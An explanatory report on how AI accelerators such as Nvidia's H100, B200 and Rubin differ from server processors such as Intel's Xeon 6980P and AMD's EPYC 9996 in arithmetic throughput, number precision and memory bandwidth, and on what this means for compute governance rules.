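# How AI accelerators differ from server processors, and what compute governance rests on the difference

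## What AI accelerators and server processors do in a data center

An AI accelerator is a data-center chip specialized for the parallel arithmetic of training and running AI models. A server processor is the general-purpose chip that does nearly everything else in a data center, including running websites and databases and handling payments and email. Both sit in servers, which are rack-mounted computers that do work for other computers over a network. Companies such as Amazon and Microsoft rent out servers by the hour or the second, a business known as the cloud. Governments have begun to write rules for accelerators, and they want those rules not to affect ordinary cloud computing. Whether that can work depends on how much the two kinds of chip differ, which is easiest to see in the jobs they do.

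A transistor is a microscopic switch, and every circuit that adds, multiplies or stores numbers is made of transistors. Factories make them by the billion on round slices of silicon called wafers, then cut each wafer into rectangles called dies. The chip a customer buys is one or more dies in a protective package. Nvidia's H100, an accelerator, has 80 billion transistors, according to PNY's *NVIDIA H100 Tensor Core GPU*. AMD's EPYC 9996, a server processor, combines eight computing dies in one package, according to XPU.pub's *AMD Epyc 9006 package and die*.

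### A web shop answers a request

Suppose a customer of a web shop clicks on a pair of shoes. The shop's server reads the address that the browser sent and picks the program that handles product pages. The program checks the customer's login, and if the login has expired, it sends a different page and stops. Otherwise it requests the price and stock from the database and waits. If the size is out of stock, it fetches similar shoes. Then it adds tax for the customer's country, assembles the page and sends it. This work involves very little arithmetic. It consists of many short, different steps, and at several points the next step depends on the result of the one before.

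The chip for this job is the central processing unit (CPU), and a server processor is a CPU made for servers. Its main parts are its cores, each of which works through its own list of instructions independently, so one core can check a login while another assembles a page for someone else. A good part of a core's silicon does no arithmetic. Some of it predicts which way the next "if" will go, so the core can start on the likely branch early. Some is cache, a small store of fast memory for data the core will probably need again soon. AMD's EPYC 9996 has 256 cores, 1,024 megabytes of cache and a top speed of 4.1 billion clock cycles a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD’s 256-core Epyc 9996 ‘Venice’ claims up to a 3.4x jump*.

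Tom's Hardware also reports that in AMD's own test with NGINX, a common web-server program, the chip answered 28.8 million requests a second, against 10.2 million for Intel's Xeon 6980P. Spread over 256 cores, that is about 112,000 requests per core per second, or 9 microseconds each (18 if the test machine held two of the chips, as servers often do). A load generator produced the requests, and a real product page, with its login check and database lookup, would take much longer. Still, the figures suggest how short the pieces of work can be, and each piece is independent of the others.

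### A language model takes one step

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for combining them with text. It produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Nearly all the work is multiplying input numbers by weights and adding the results. For example, if the inputs are 2 and −1 and the weights are 0.5 and 3, the output is 0.5 × 2 + 3 × (−1) = −2. Each multiplication and each addition is a floating-point operation, which is arithmetic on numbers that can have a fractional part.

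A real model does this with thousands of inputs and thousands of outputs at once. A block with 8,192 of each has 8,192 × 8,192 weights, about 67 million, and each weight requires one multiplication and one addition. A whole model with 70 billion weights therefore needs about 140 billion operations per token, not counting some smaller computations, or about 42 trillion for a 300-token answer.

No output in a block depends on another, so a chip could in principle compute all 8,192 at once. The calculations also have no conditional branches, so the order of operations is fixed before the step begins, whatever the text is about. A 2020 report by CSET, a security research center at Georgetown University, described the calculations as "identical, predictable, independent". A chip for such work needs hardly any of the circuits that predict branches and can use the space for multipliers instead.

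That is roughly what a graphics processing unit (GPU) does. Engineers first built GPUs to color the pixels of a screen, which also takes one small calculation repeated millions of times. A GPU has far more arithmetic units than a CPU, and the units share their control circuits. On Nvidia's chips, one instruction makes 32 of them perform the same operation at once. The data-center models also have matrix units, which Nvidia calls Tensor Cores, that multiply small blocks of numbers in one step. Amazon, which designs both CPUs and accelerators, describes GPUs and other accelerators as having "thousands of smaller cores". These cores do not each follow their own list of instructions, so a GPU's core count can't be meaningfully compared with a CPU's.

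A GPU would handle the shop requests inefficiently. If 32 requests run on 32 lockstep units and half the customers have valid logins, the GPU has to run the branch for valid logins while 16 units idle, then the branch for expired logins while the other 16 idle. After a few more branches, most of the units are idle most of the time. A CPU would run the language model correctly but more slowly, by an amount that has to be measured. In 2020, CSET put the advantage of specialized chips at "tens or even thousands of times", but server processors did not yet have matrix units. Some do now, and Intel lists a set called AMX among the features of its Xeon 6 processors.

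Language models can also work with less precise numbers than the web shop needs. Number precision is the count of bits (binary digits) that a chip uses for each number. Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 values, eight bits 256 and four bits 16. A shop that stored its prices in 8-bit numbers would charge people the wrong amounts, but in a model with billions of weights the rounding errors mostly cancel out. Common formats for AI have therefore shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and halving the precision roughly doubles the number of operations a chip can do per second, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from a research group that tracks AI hardware. It also halves the memory that the weights take up. A model's 70 billion weights fill 140 gigabytes at 16 bits but 70 gigabytes at 8 bits, which just fits into the 80 gigabytes of memory on one H100.

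### Training and inference

Running a finished model, as in the step above, is called inference. Training is the earlier process that sets the weights. The model predicts the next token of a text that already exists, and software measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Calculating those adjustments takes about twice as many operations as the prediction, so the usual rule of thumb is six operations per weight per token for training and two for inference.

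The difference in scale comes from the amount of text. Training 70 billion weights on two trillion tokens takes 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion operations, or 8.4 × 10²³. A chip doing 10¹⁵ operations per second would take 27 years. Ten thousand such chips would take just under a day if they never had to wait for one another, though in practice they do. This is why developers train large models on thousands of accelerators at once. According to *How AI Chips Are Made*, an introduction from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, OpenAI reportedly used 25,000 Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100, for GPT-4.

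### Which chips count as accelerators

Nvidia's data-center GPUs are the best-known accelerators, but Google's TPU (tensor processing unit) and Amazon's Trainium are accelerators too. The TPU and Trainium are application-specific integrated circuits, which are chips designed for one type of work. Nvidia's GPUs are more flexible. IAPS points out that they keep features unrelated to deep learning, such as some for genomics, and Nvidia advertises the H100 for scientific simulation as well as AI. So an accelerator in a data center doesn't prove that somebody is doing AI. Also, not every GPU is an accelerator in the sense used here, because makers optimize many gaming GPUs for graphics.

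Authors differ on what counts as an AI accelerator. CSET includes field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits the owner can reconfigure after manufacture. IAPS uses the term "AI accelerator" only for the finished device that a manufacturer builds the chip into. In this report, the term always means the chip.

### Both kinds of chip in one machine

Every accelerator server also needs server processors to start the operating system, fetch data from storage, hand work to the accelerators and handle network traffic. Nvidia's DGX B200, for example, has eight Blackwell GPUs and two Intel Xeon CPUs. The newer Vera Rubin NVL72, which fills a rack, combines 72 Rubin GPUs with 36 Vera CPUs, which Nvidia designed itself. That is one CPU for every two GPUs, compared with one for every four in the DGX B200.

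Answering a chatbot's users also takes both kinds of chip. If the customer asks the shop's chatbot about shoe sizes, a CPU receives the question, checks the login and turns the text into tokens. An accelerator computes the answer token by token, and a CPU sends it back. The CPU's share of the work grows with AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by operating other software, because the programs an agent runs and the databases it searches are general-purpose work. Amazon says that Meta is deploying tens of millions of cores of Graviton, Amazon's server processor, for agents, and AMD markets the EPYC 9996 for running them. Both companies have chips to sell and may overstate the demand, but it is plausible that agents need more work from CPUs. Some of the computing behind an AI product therefore happens on chips that are not accelerators.

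Software divides a cloud server into virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system. A customer rents an instance, which is usually one virtual machine but occasionally a whole server. Each core of the EPYC 9996 can run two streams of instructions (threads) at once, and AMD counts each thread as one virtual CPU, so the chip has 512 virtual CPUs. At four virtual CPUs per instance, a modest size, 128 customers could share one chip, with the shoe shop alongside a clinic's booking system and a school's website. Owners can split accelerators too, though Nvidia allows at most seven parts per H100. Large AI jobs instead spread one customer's work over thousands of chips.

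### Compute governance

Compute governance means influencing how people develop and use AI by monitoring or controlling the computing hardware it needs ("compute" is the field's word for computing power). The reasoning is that chips are physical objects that few companies can make, while data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that hardware is governable because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because its supply chain is concentrated. The paper discusses measures including an international registry of chips, reports from cloud providers on large training runs, and physical limits on the links between chips. Sastry, Heim and colleagues do not all agree on which of these would be desirable. Some compute governance is already in force, most prominently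 the US controls on exports of advanced accelerators to China, which date from October 2022.

Sastry and colleagues also recommend that compute governance exclude non-AI computing and small-scale AI computing. They focus on "data center-grade, high-end chips targeted at AI use cases". This limit works only if a regulator can tell those chips from the rest and write a rule that covers AI computing without covering ordinary cloud computing. A rule that included server processors would affect the clinic and the school. A rule confined to accelerators would spare them, but it would miss any AI work that runs on CPUs and would still cover a physicist who runs simulations on H100s.

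### The chips used for comparison

To answer that question with numbers, the same five chips will serve throughout.

| Chip | Kind | Size | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | Accelerator | 80 GB of memory | Released in 2022 |
| Nvidia B200 | Accelerator | 180 GB of memory | Released in 2024 |
| Nvidia Rubin GPU | Accelerator | 288 GB of memory | Shipping since 2026 |
| Intel Xeon 6980P | Server processor | 128 cores, 504 MB of cache | On sale |
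| AMD EPYC 9996 | Server processor | 256 cores, 1,024 MB of cache | Launch planned for late 2026 |

The H100 is no longer the fastest accelerator, but analysts still count stocks of mixed chips in H100-equivalents. The B200 belongs to the next generation, Blackwell. Rubin is the newest generation available to customers. Nvidia announced on November 17, 2026 that the Vera Rubin NVL72 had shipped, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* covers its first quarter of production shipments.

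The two server processors are further apart in age. TechRadar's *AMD's Venice is the first 2nm x86 server chip* gives the fourth quarter of 2026 as AMD's target for the EPYC 9996, so most published figures for it come from AMD. The Xeon has been on the market longer, and Intel has since released a model with more threads, the 6990E+.

Nvidia sells several versions of the H100, including the SXM, which draws up to 700 watts, and the NVL, which has 94 gigabytes of memory, uses less power and is somewhat slower. The figures here are for the SXM version.

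## How to compare their arithmetic speed

The standard measure of a chip's arithmetic speed is its peak throughput, the most operations it can do per second at a stated number precision. With 16-bit numbers, the H100's peak is about 12 times that of AMD's EPYC 9996 but only about 4 times that of Intel's Xeon 6980P. The Xeon has half as many cores as the EPYC but a higher peak, because each of its cores contains a small matrix unit. The gap between the two kinds of chip therefore depends heavily on which server processor is used for the comparison. People also commonly miscalculate it by a factor of two because they misread the datasheets.

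### What a server processor spends its silicon on

A core in a server processor uses much of its silicon to keep one list of instructions moving. Suppose the instructions are to fetch a price from memory, multiply it by the tax rate, fetch the customer's name, and put the name in capitals. A fetch from main memory can take a few hundred clock cycles, and a simple core would sit idle until the price arrived. A core with out-of-order execution scans ahead for instructions whose inputs are ready and runs those first, so it can process the name while waiting for the price. It then has to put the results back in the original order, and if it predicted a branch wrongly, it has to discard everything it did after that branch. The circuits that keep track of this take up space and use power.

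The EPYC 9996 has Zen 6c cores, a denser variant of AMD's Zen 6 core. Zen 6 is eight instructions wide, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD pubs first Zen 6 document for developers*. Each core can therefore handle up to eight instructions per clock cycle if it finds enough that don't depend on one another. The EPYC 9996 also has plenty of cache, with 128 megabytes for each die of 32 cores, or 4 megabytes per core, according to XPU.pub.

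Server processors can do some arithmetic in parallel too. AMD's and Intel's both have vector instructions called AVX-512, which work on 512 bits at a time. One instruction can multiply sixteen pairs of 32-bit numbers, or thirty-two pairs of 16-bit numbers.

### What an accelerator spends its silicon on

The part of an Nvidia GPU that best corresponds to a CPU core is the streaming multiprocessor (SM), because each SM has its own control circuits. The H100 has 132 SMs, according to Nvidia (2022), and each contains 128 simple lanes for 32-bit arithmetic, for a total of 16,896. These lanes are the "cores" that Nvidia advertises. The SMs share 50 megabytes of cache, less than 0.4 megabytes each, and each SM has another quarter of a megabyte of its own. An SM has little need for out-of-order execution because it handles work in groups that each fill 32 lanes, and when one group is waiting for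 memory, it switches to another whose data has arrived. This works well as long as there is a lot of independent work, which a language model provides.

The lanes explain little of the H100's lead, though. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, lists 134 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the lanes and 989 trillion for the tensor cores, Nvidia's matrix units. By the calculation below, the EPYC 9996 would also reach 134 trillion if all its cores could run at their top clock speed. The match is partly a coincidence, since the EPYC is four years newer. But without its tensor cores, the H100 would have no great advantage over a current server processor in peak 16-bit arithmetic.

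To see what a tensor core does, take two small matrices. The first has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the second has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Each entry of the product combines a row of the first with a column of the second:

- top left: 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19
- top right: 1 × 6 + 2 × 8 = 22
- bottom left: 3 × 5 + 4 × 7 = 43
- bottom right: 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50

That is eight multiplications, each followed by an addition to a running total. Engineers call the pair a multiply-add.

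Ordinary lanes would each compute one entry of the product. One instruction makes the four lanes compute 1 × 5, 1 × 6, 3 × 5 and 3 × 6, and a second makes them add 2 × 7, 2 × 8, 4 × 7 and 4 × 8. Each lane fetches two numbers per instruction, for 16 fetches in all, although the matrices contain only eight numbers. A tensor core takes both matrices in one instruction. It reads each number once, sends it to both of the multipliers that need it, and does all eight multiply-adds together. The saving grows with the size of the block, because in an 8-by-8 product each number goes to eight multipliers. A tensor core in the H100 can do 512 multiply-adds per clock with 16-bit numbers, which is the number an 8-by-8 product requires.

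Google's TPU gets the same saving with a systolic array, a grid of cells that each hold one weight. Inputs move through the grid from left to right and running totals move from top to bottom, one cell per clock cycle. In the example above, the top two cells hold 5 and 6 and the bottom two hold 7 and 8. The top row receives 1 and then 3, while the bottom row receives 2 and then 4, starting one clock cycle later.

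1. The top-left cell computes 1 × 5 = 5. It passes the 5 down and the 1 to the right.
2. The bottom-left cell adds 2 × 7 to the 5 and outputs 19. The top-right cell computes 1 × 6 = 6, and the top-left cell starts on the next row with 3 × 5 = 15.
3. The bottom-right cell adds 2 × 8 to the 6 and outputs 22. The bottom-left cell adds 4 × 7 to the 15 and outputs 43, and the top-right cell computes 3 × 6 = 18.
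4. The bottom-right cell adds 4 × 8 to the 18 and outputs 50.

The four cells could have done 16 multiply-adds in four clocks but did only eight, so half their capacity went unused. With a thousand input rows instead of two, the job would take 1,002 clocks and the cells would be busy 99.8% of the time. Systolic arrays are therefore efficient on large matrices and wasteful on small ones. They also need hardly any control circuits, because the cells don't have to fetch instructions or look up addresses.

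### The matrix unit in a server processor

Intel's version, Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), first appeared in the fourth generation of Xeon processors. According to Intel, each core has eight one-kilobyte registers, called tiles, and a multiplication engine attached to them. The engine is a grid of multiply-add units. Its only operation, according to WikiChip Fuse's *The x86 Advanced Matrix Extension (AMX) Brings Matrix Operations*, is to multiply two tiles and add the product to a third.

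A tile can hold 16 rows of 32 numbers at 16 bits. Multiplying two full tiles gives 16 × 16 outputs, each a sum of 32 products, so one instruction performs 8,192 multiply-adds, or 16,384 operations. Intel's Chinese-language brief on AMX (2023) gives the speed as 1,024 operations per clock for each core, so the instruction occupies the engine for 16 clocks. With 8-bit whole numbers, the speed is 2,048 operations per clock. The previous generation of Xeons, which had only AVX-512, performed 256 operations per clock with 8-bit numbers and 64 with 32-bit numbers.

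### Calculating peak throughput

The formula is

**peak throughput = cores × operations per core per clock × clock rate**

For the H100, Tirumala and Wong (2024), in *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform*, give 2,048 multiply-adds per SM per clock at 16 bits. A multiply-add counts as two operations, so that is 4,096. The H100's official 16-bit peak, without the sparsity feature discussed below, is 989 trillion operations per second, which implies a clock of 1.83 gigahertz:

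132 × 4,096 × 1.83 billion = 989 trillion

For the EPYC 9996, the calculation uses AMD's listed base clock of 2.55 gigahertz and assumes that each core matches Intel's AVX-512 rates of 256 operations per clock at 8 bits and 128 at 16 bits (twice the 32-bit rate, since twice as many numbers fit). For the Xeon 6980P, it assumes the AMX rates of fourth-generation Xeons and a round 2 gigahertz. Each extra half gigahertz would add 66 trillion operations per second to the Xeon's 16-bit peak with AMX.

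| Chip and circuits | Cores | 16-bit operations per core per clock | Clock (GHz) | 16-bit peak (trillion/s) | 8-bit peak (trillion/s) | Chips to match one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, tensor cores | 132 | 4,096 | 1.83 | 989 | 1,979 | 1 |
| B200, tensor cores | not in datasheet | 8,192 | not in datasheet | 2,250 | 4,500 | 0.44 |
| Xeon 6980P, AMX | 128 | 1,024 | 2 (assumed) | 262 | 524 | 3.8 |
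| Xeon 6980P, AVX-512 only | 128 | 128 | 2 (assumed) | 33 | 66 | 30 |
| EPYC 9996, AVX-512 | 256 | 128 (assumed) | 2.55 | 84 | 167 | 12 |

The B200's peak speeds come from Nvidia's Blackwell datasheet and apply to the version in eight-GPU HGX servers, where each GPU draws up to 1,000 watts. A version that draws up to 1,200 watts is 11% faster. The table omits Rubin, which is faster still and would only widen the gap.

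The H100 and the Xeon have almost the same number of cores and similar clock speeds. Nearly all of the difference in their arithmetic speed comes from the matrix units, where an SM does four times as many operations per clock as a Xeon core. The Xeon's peak is a quarter of the H100's with AMX, but only a thirtieth if the software uses only AVX-512. The lower end of CSET's 2020 range of "tens or even thousands" still fits comparisons with processors that lack matrix units or don't use them. A B200 has 69 times the peak of the Xeon using only AVX-512, 27 times that of the EPYC, and less than 9 times that of the Xeon using AMX.

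A chip can be a third as fast as another at matrix arithmetic and still be faster at ordinary server work, so the Xeon's lead in matrix arithmetic doesn't make it the better server processor. PCQuest reports that AMD's new EPYC generation is now on general sale, and that AMD claims the EPYC 9996 has up to 2.2 times the performance of Xeon 6980P systems. That figure is AMD's own, under conditions it chose.

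### Where comparisons go wrong

Some sources count multiply-adds, and others count individual operations, two per multiply-add. Tirumala and Wong's table counts multiply-adds and Intel's brief counts operations, so comparing their figures directly makes an SM look twice as fast as a Xeon core, when it is four times as fast. On Intel's support forum, a user named oleotiger1 tried to reproduce Intel's figure of 64 operations per clock and got 32 by counting each multiply-add as one operation.

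Sparsity accounts for another factor of two in quoted speeds. When two of every four neighboring weights in a model are zero, Nvidia's tensor cores can skip the zeros and finish in half the time. Nvidia counts the skipped operations as if the chip had done them, so its product page lists the H100's peak as 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, with an asterisk. An early H100 datasheet from Nvidia (2024) explains that the figures include sparsity and are half as high without it. Most models have few weights that are exactly zero unless a developer prunes them, so the lower figure, which the industry calls dense, is the one to use.

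Even specialized sites confuse dense and sparse figures. CodeSOTA's *B200. Specs, benchmarks, $/hr* (2026) lists 4,500 trillion 16-bit operations as the B200's dense figure and cites Nvidia's datasheet, which gives that number as the sparse figure. Dividing it by the H100's dense 989 would make a B200 seem 4.5 times as fast as an H100, when the right ratio is 2.3. AMD (2026) advertises 20,000 trillion 8-bit operations for its newest accelerator, the MI455X. A buyer would need to know whether that figure is dense or sparse before comparing it with the B200's 8-bit figures, which are 4,500 dense and 9,000 sparse.

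Comparing chips at different precisions can inflate the ratio further. In a post on Blackwell Ultra, the successor to the B200's design, Nvidia claims 7.5 times the performance of the H100 by dividing 15,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits by 2,000 trillion at 8 bits. With 8-bit numbers on both chips, the ratio is 2.5. Because the H100 can't calculate in 4 bits, a model that tolerates 4 bits would gain the full 7.5 times, but other models would not. Intel similarly advertises a 16-fold gain from AMX by comparing its speed on 16-bit numbers with the older chip's speed on 32-bit numbers.

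Even "8-bit" is ambiguous, because an 8-bit number can be a whole number (INT8) or a floating-point number (FP8). The H100 and B200 handle both at the same speed, but Lockwood's notes on the B300, a Blackwell Ultra chip, give 4,500 trillion operations per second for FP8 and only 154 trillion for INT8. So on paper the Xeon 6980P with AMX, at 524 trillion, is more than three times as fast at INT8 as one of Nvidia's most powerful accelerators. That doesn't make the Xeon the better AI chip, but a careless rule or spreadsheet could rank it higher. US export rules adjust for the length of the number, as a later section explains.

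The comparison also depends on which clock rate is used. At the EPYC's top speed of 4.1 gigahertz, its 16-bit peak would be 134 trillion operations per second instead of 84 trillion, which would cut the H100's lead from 12 times to about 7. A processor normally reaches its top clock with only some of its cores busy, so the base clock is the safer choice. But Nvidia's figures assume a boost clock, so the table is somewhat unfair to the server processors. Nvidia also assumes different clocks within one chip. Its figure for the H100's ordinary lanes, 67 trillion at 32 bits, implies 1.98 gigahertz rather than the 1.83 of the tensor cores, presumably because the tensor cores draw more power and can't run as fast.

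### Sustained speed

A chip reaches its peak speed only if every unit has work in every clock cycle. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) tested how close the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, comes to its peak. With the newest instructions and matrices full of zeros, the chip reached more than 95% of its peak. It was slower with random numbers, probably because multiplying zeros switches fewer transistors and so uses less power, which lets the chip maintain its clock speed. With the older instructions used on previous GPUs, it averaged 62.9% of its peak.

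*The Tensor-Core Beamformer* (2025), which presents a signal-processing library, reports a similar result for the GH200, which joins a CPU to a GPU of the H100's generation. A separate benchmark, cudapeak, tested the tensor cores through an older programming interface and reached about 65% of the expected peak. Software one generation out of date can therefore leave about a third of the chip's tensor-core speed unused.

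A low measurement can result from the test program rather than the chip. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) reports 965 trillion operations per second at 16 bits on a B200 and about 1,920 trillion at FP8, each around 43% of the datasheet peak for its format. But the same tests reached 3,929 trillion at INT8, or 87% of the peak, and the B200 has the same peak for INT8 and FP8. This suggests that the floating-point test programs did not keep the tensor cores fully occupied.

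Measurements of AMX are scarcer. OmoriYu (2025), in *Intel AMX (Advanced Matrix Extension) Explained (Introduction)*, compared it with AVX-512 on the same processors, using OpenBLAS, a free library of matrix routines. The comparison was again of 16-bit arithmetic on AMX with 32-bit on AVX-512. In theory AMX should have been 16 times as fast, but it was 11.7 times as fast on one core and only twice as fast on 112. AVX-512 can't have exceeded its own peak, so if both ran at the same clock speed, AMX reached at most 73% of its peak on one core and at most an eighth on 112. OmoriYu suspects that the clock frequency and the state of the software explain the shortfall.

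If the Xeon 6980P also reached only an eighth of its peak, an H100 running at 63 to 95% of its own would be 19 to 29 times as fast, not 4. An eighth is probably too low, because OmoriYu's article first appeared in Japanese in 2023, when AMX was new, and libraries have had time to improve. Tom's Hardware's *Intel Claims Sapphire Rapids up to 7X Faster Than AMD EPYC Genoa* reports Intel's claim that its chip was up to seven times faster than an AMD chip with the same number of cores and no matrix units. Intel chose those tests, but a lead of that size would be hard to get without AMX working reasonably well.

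All of these are short tests of the arithmetic circuits, and the Beamformer test was designed to avoid loading data from the GPU's main memory. A real training run also has to wait for memory and for other chips, so it sustains a lower arithmetic speed.

### What lower precision has contributed

Shorter numbers make a chip faster because the same wiring delivers more of them per clock and the multipliers for them are smaller. In Tirumala and Wong's table, a Blackwell SM does 4,096 multiply-adds per clock at 16 bits, 8,192 at 8 bits and 16,384 at 4 bits. (Six-bit numbers run at the 8-bit rate, so they save memory but no time.)

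Shorter numbers have been a large part of accelerators' progress. Nvidia broke down the H100's roughly sixfold gain over its predecessor, the A100, into 22% more SMs, twice the work per SM, a clock about 1.3 times as fast, and another doubling from 8-bit numbers. Without 8-bit numbers, the gain would have been a little over threefold. From the A100 to the B200, the best dense peak rose from 312 trillion operations per second, at 16 bits, to 9,000 trillion, at 4 bits. That 29-fold gain is a factor of 4 from shorter numbers multiplied by 7.2 from everything else. But the B200 also has about twice as much silicon. Per square millimeter, the other improvements come to a factor of about 3.7, slightly less than the 4 from shorter numbers.

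A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so 4-bit formats need a way to cover a wider range. Nvidia's format, NVFP4, gives every block of 16 numbers a shared 8-bit scale factor, so that one block can cover tiny weights and the next one large weights. The scale factor adds half a bit per number. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, Tirumala and Wong report that a model with 340 billion weights scored 81.1 with both 16-bit and 4-bit numbers. A smaller model scored 64.2 with 16-bit numbers and 64.5 with 4-bit numbers, but rounding shouldn't improve a model, so the difference is probably noise. These are Nvidia's own results on one exam, and they concern inference. Training at 4 bits is harder because each adjustment to a weight is so small that rounding can erase it.

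Epoch AI judges that developers had captured most of the easy gains from lower precision by 2025, and sees little or no room below 4 bits. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and only two more would lead to a single bit. Nvidia has already increased 4-bit speed in another way. Blackwell Ultra has the same 208 billion transistors as Blackwell but does 50% more 4-bit operations. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* reports that this came at the expense of INT8 and 64-bit arithmetic. At 64 bits, which scientific simulations often need, the B300 (Blackwell Ultra) does 1.2 trillion operations per second, compared with 37 trillion for the B200 (Blackwell).

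Server processors began making these gains later and have more of them still to come. AMD's *ZenDNN 6.0* (2026), a software library for running AI models on CPUs, adds 16-bit floating-point support for the new EPYC generation. Intel's next large Xeon, Diamond Rapids, is due in 2027 and should support FP8, according to TechRadar's *Want a quad socket server with 768 cores*. Intel (2026) promises up to 256 cores and an improved AMX. Even at the old AMX rates and 2 gigahertz, 256 cores would have a 16-bit peak of 524 trillion operations per second, more than half that of an H100.

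## How to compare memory, connections between chips, and power

The H100 has about 12 times the EPYC 9996's peak throughput at 16 bits, but it can produce text only about twice as fast when a language model serves a single user. Both chips finish the arithmetic quickly and then wait for more weights to arrive from memory. Memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read from or write to its memory per second, therefore sets the speed of this job and many others. For jobs that run on thousands of chips, the links between the chips also matter.

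### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline rule

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program performs for each byte it moves between the chip and its memory. Adding two long lists of 16-bit numbers has a low intensity, because each addition reads four bytes and writes two. Multiplying two 8,192 by 8,192 matrices performs about 2,700 operations per byte, because the chip uses each number in thousands of multiplications after reading it.

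Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, gave a rule for the highest speed a program can reach:

**attainable speed = the lesser of peak throughput and memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity**

On a graph, the limit rises with intensity until it reaches the chip's peak, then stays flat, like a roof. The corner, called the ridge point, is where intensity equals peak throughput divided by bandwidth. A program with intensity below that leaves arithmetic units idle, no matter how well written it is. Williams and colleagues use the term "operational intensity" because they count only traffic that gets past the caches to main memory, but papers on language models mostly use the older name, "arithmetic intensity", for the same quantity.

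The Roofline paper's example shows how arithmetic speed can mislead. AMD's Opteron X4 had slightly more than four times the peak arithmetic speed of its predecessor, the X2, but the same memory bandwidth. The ridge point, the intensity a program needs to reach peak speed, therefore rose from 1.0 to 4.4 operations per byte, and a program with an intensity of 1 or less gained nothing from the newer chip.

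A server processor's memory bandwidth is the number of memory channels, which are parallel connections to the memory modules, multiplied by the transfers per second on each channel and the 8 bytes carried per transfer. The new EPYC generation has up to 16 channels at 12.8 billion transfers per second, according to AMD (2026), which gives 16 × 12.8 × 8, or 1,638 gigabytes per second. Intel's Xeon 6+ has 12 channels at 8 billion transfers per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's make-or-break 18A process node debuts for data center*, which gives 768 gigabytes per second. The table lists the same bandwidth for the Xeon 6980P, which is an assumption.

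| Chip | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Memory | Ridge point at 16 bits (operations per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 3.35 | 80 GB | 295 |
| B200 | 8 | 180 GB | 281 |
| Rubin GPU | 19.2 | 288 GB | 208 |
| Xeon 6980P, AMX | 0.77 (assumed) | about 4 TB (assumed) | 341 |
| EPYC 9996 | 1.64 | about 4 TB (assumed) | 51 |

The Rubin figure comes from Nvidia's page on the NVL72 rack. Nvidia's page on eight-GPU servers gives 22 terabytes per second but marks it as preliminary.

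### One user

The model with 70 billion weights at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. For each token, the chip reads all 70 gigabytes once and does 140 billion operations, so the intensity is 2 operations per byte.

The H100 can read 3,350 gigabytes per second from memory and has to read 70 gigabytes per token, so it can generate at most 48 tokens per second. At two operations per byte, it performs 6.7 trillion operations per second at that rate, compared with its 8-bit peak of 1,979 trillion. The same division of memory bandwidth by 70 gigabytes gives upper limits of 23 tokens per second for the EPYC 9996, 11 for the Xeon, 114 for the B200 and 274 for Rubin.

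The H100 uses about 0.3% of its peak arithmetic throughput here. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) reaches the same fraction for 16-bit weights, and adds that no improvement to the low-level software can raise it above a fraction of one percent. The Xeon's matrix units (AMX) give it three times the EPYC's peak throughput, but it produces tokens half as fast as the EPYC. A large cache doesn't solve the problem, because even the EPYC's holds only about 1 of the 70 gigabytes.

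*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes processing the prompt, which is limited by arithmetic, from generating the answer, which is limited by memory. The chip has the whole prompt at the start, so it can read each weight once and apply it to every token. Processing a 2,000-token prompt requires 280 trillion operations, which take at least 0.14 seconds on the H100 and 1.7 seconds on the EPYC. Generating a 300-token answer then takes at least 6.3 seconds on the H100 and 12.8 seconds on the EPYC. The H100 is 12 times as fast in the first phase and twice as fast in the second, so it finishes the whole job in slightly less than half the time.

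All of these are limits, and real chips fall short of them by different amounts. In 2008 tests by Williams and colleagues, IBM's Cell reached 47.0 gigabytes per second on a standard memory benchmark, 92% of its nominal bandwidth. An Intel Xeon reached 5.9, or 28% of its nominal read bandwidth. For current chips, *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) divides the calculated minimum time per token by the median of 30 measured steps. A ratio of 0.5 would mean a token took twice the minimum time set by memory. This ratio would help anyone choosing between two chips for this work, because a twofold lead in specifications could easily vanish in practice.

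### Many users at once

Serving one user at a time leaves most of an accelerator's computing capacity idle, so operators batch requests from many users and compute one token for each user in the same step. The chip still reads the weights once per step, but it uses each weight for every user. With *b* users, the intensity is 2*b* operations per byte, so an H100 would need about 295 users to reach its ridge point.

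It can't get there with this model, because each user also needs memory. A language model keeps intermediate results for every earlier token in a conversation, so that it doesn't have to compute them again. This store is the key-value cache (KV cache), and the chip reads all of it for each new token. Its size per token is

**2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number**

where the heads are the parallel parts of each layer that look back over the text. Suppose the model has 80 layers with 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers each, at one byte per number. Each token then takes up 164 kilobytes, and a conversation of 4,000 tokens takes up 0.66 gigabytes. Users share the weights but not their caches, so the data read in each step is the weights plus the number of users times the cache, as *Coverage-Verified Sparse Attention* (2026) also calculates it.

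The weights leave 10 gigabytes free on an H100, enough for 15 such conversations. Each step then reads 79.8 gigabytes in 24 milliseconds, so every user gets 42 tokens per second instead of 48, and the chip produces 630 in total instead of 48. The table repeats the calculation for the other chips. (Real software needs some memory of its own, so slightly fewer users would fit.)

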